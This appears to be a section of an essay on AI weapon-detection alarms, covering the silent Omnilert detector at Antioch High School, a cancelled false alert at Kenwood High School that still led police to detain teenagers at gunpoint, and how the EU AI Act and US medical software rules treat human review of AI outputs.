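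A gun detector's alert is easy to check because it comes with a picture. A reviewer who sees a bag of crisps in it can reject the alert without a heat map or any knowledge of the network. A heat map on an X-ray helps much less. It shows the clinician where to look, but deciding whether that part of the lung is diseased is as hard as it was without the map.

### Antioch: a silent alarm

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killed a 16-year-old girl and then killed himself. Omnilert's detector raised no alarm. According to Futurism, the school district had approved a $1 million contract for the system in 2023. NewsChannel 5 reports that the school had no traditional metal detectors at the time.

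Blame depends on whether a camera captured the gun, and Omnilert says none did. If one did, the detector missed it. Otherwise, the fault lies in where the cameras pointed, or in buying a camera system to detect a weapon that a student can carry under clothing.

In a lawsuit filed on 1 May 2026, Antonyous Henin, whose arm was grazed by a bullet, alleges that both the product and its installation were at fault. He accuses Omnilert of product liability, negligent misrepresentation and breaches of Tennessee's consumer protection law, and System Integrations, which installed the product, of negligence in installing, configuring, testing and maintaining it. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*, he alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known that detection could fail because of camera placement, distance, angle, lighting or the visibility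 of the weapon.

An institution relies on an alarm before an emergency, when it decides which other precautions to do without, though probably no one in the cafeteria felt safe because a computer was silent. Within days of the shooting, the district installed Evolv weapons scanners at Antioch, and it later approved more weapons detection for all its high schools. Its response resembled that of the students with the miss-prone aid, who stopped relying on the aid's silence and looked for themselves.

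David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, doubts that such alarms address the main problem. Futurism quotes him as saying that he had never seen a school shooting "where there was a lack of notification". This is a strong objection to an alarm that sounds after shooting has begun, since everyone nearby hears the shots. The objection is weaker if the alarm could warn people beforehand, as Omnilert had advertised, but no such warning came at Antioch.

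### Kenwood: a cancelled alarm

Nine months later, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), except the dispatch time, which comes from the students' complaint.

| Time on 20 October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
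| 7.04 pm | Omnilert's alert reaches the district |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer |
| 7.21 pm | The police send officers |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives |

According to the complaint, many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made the four teenagers kneel, then handcuffed and searched them, but found no weapon. The alert had been void for about 17 minutes when the first officer arrived.

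Maryland's Inspector General for Education published findings the following month. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the findings, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that zooming in on a phone could hide the cancellation message. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to police, who told her that officers had already cleared the school grounds.

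Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. According to Baltimore County Public Schools, administrators outside the safety office got such messages only for their information. But it is odd to send a principal a picture of a possible gunman without expecting the principal to act on it. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove this. The inspector general found that it had given no individual training.

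The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, move staff from text messages to Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same thing, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved.

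Omnilert and the inspector general partly agree about what set off the detector. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports that a company spokesman blamed the way Allen held the bag, its colouring and the lighting, while the inspector general blamed Allen's hand. They disagree about whether the bag mattered. Allen's family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software does not consider race. That does not rule out bias, because a network can make more errors for one group without taking race as an input. To find out whether this one does, someone would have to compare its false-alarm rates between groups.

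The human reviewers disagreed too. Omnilert's monitoring team approved the image before the district saw it, and the company's spokesman said it still looked like a gun to most people. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. District officials also recognised a bag, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint. Human reviewers therefore make errors as well, and at Kenwood the district's reviewers corrected one made by Omnilert's team.

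According to the inspector general, the principal overlooked the cancellation, but the students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that she overrode it. The complaint alleges that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the image. If she did, that may help explain how the error spread. Cancelling an alert changes its status in the software but not in a screenshot, so anyone who received only the picture had no sign that the safety staff had rejected the alert. The students also allege that the officers who responded had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

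Allen and his friends sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing them, lists the defendants as Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education and individual school and police officials. The students allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that the school district's procedures were inadequate and that Omnilert was negligent. They are asking for a ban on Omnilert and comparable systems until the county also has adequate procedures for communicating cancellations. One officer reportedly told the students, "AI is not the best," according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*.

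Omnilert has said it will respond to the complaint in court. In a statement to WMAR-2 News, it apologised for what the students went through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It also said that everyone who received the alert had received the cancellation, though people can receive a message without reading it.

Kenwood was not a case of the cry-wolf effect. The district had received thousands of alerts in two years, almost none of which had required the police, yet the principal took this one seriously enough to report it. Her response is understandable, because a principal who ignores a picture of an apparent gun risks far more blame than one who passes it on, and any one principal would have seen only a fraction of the district's false alarms. The alert also went to many people, any of whom could act on it unless the cancellation reached them all.

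### What the law asks of the human check

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and its instructions must state its accuracy and known limitations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 15 requires systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and requires makers to declare the accuracy figures in the instructions.

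These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices. The Act does not cover systems that serve only military purposes, so it would not apply to a missile-warning network.

Explanations do little to help meet Article 15, since only tests with known outcomes can establish accuracy. How much they help with the other two articles depends on what counts as interpreting an output correctly. A calibration table and an error count are enough if staff only need to know that a score of 95 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of septic shock. If they must also know why a particular patient scored 95, today's attribution methods cannot reliably tell them. Telling staff about automation bias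 is also a weak safeguard. A systematic review cited by Stein found the bias even among people who knew that the system was imperfect.

The Act does not cover the Kenwood case, but the case shows that the power to reverse an output can achieve little. District officials reversed the output within two minutes, and the harm came from people who acted on it afterwards. Making the network easier to interpret could not have prevented that harm.

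In 2016, the US Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, and its maker must not intend the professional to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images, or signals from devices such as heart monitors, cannot qualify however well it explains its recommendations. Products that do not qualify are not banned, but remain under the supervision of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can ask the maker for evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale.

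The test therefore helps determine who must check the software. The law leaves the checking to clinicians if they can judge each recommendation for themselves. Otherwise, the regulator examines the product. This division is sensible for opaque networks, provided that a maker can't pass the test with an explanation that only appears to give the basis for a recommendation. A list of Shapley values would be a poor basis for review, because two alarms with different rules can have identical values. A language model's written reasons are also a poor basis if they omit the cue that determined the verdict.

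Software can more plausibly meet the test by showing evidence about the patient. If it recommends antibiotics and displays the rising lactate, the falling blood pressure and the guideline that connects them to sepsis, a doctor can check each item and decide whether they justify treatment, even without knowing how the software chose them. This works only if the doctor has time to check and the evidence on the screen is enough to justify treatment without the software's score. Doctors have the least evidence to review when a network detects sepsis hours before they can see any sign of it, which is also when the network offers the most benefit.
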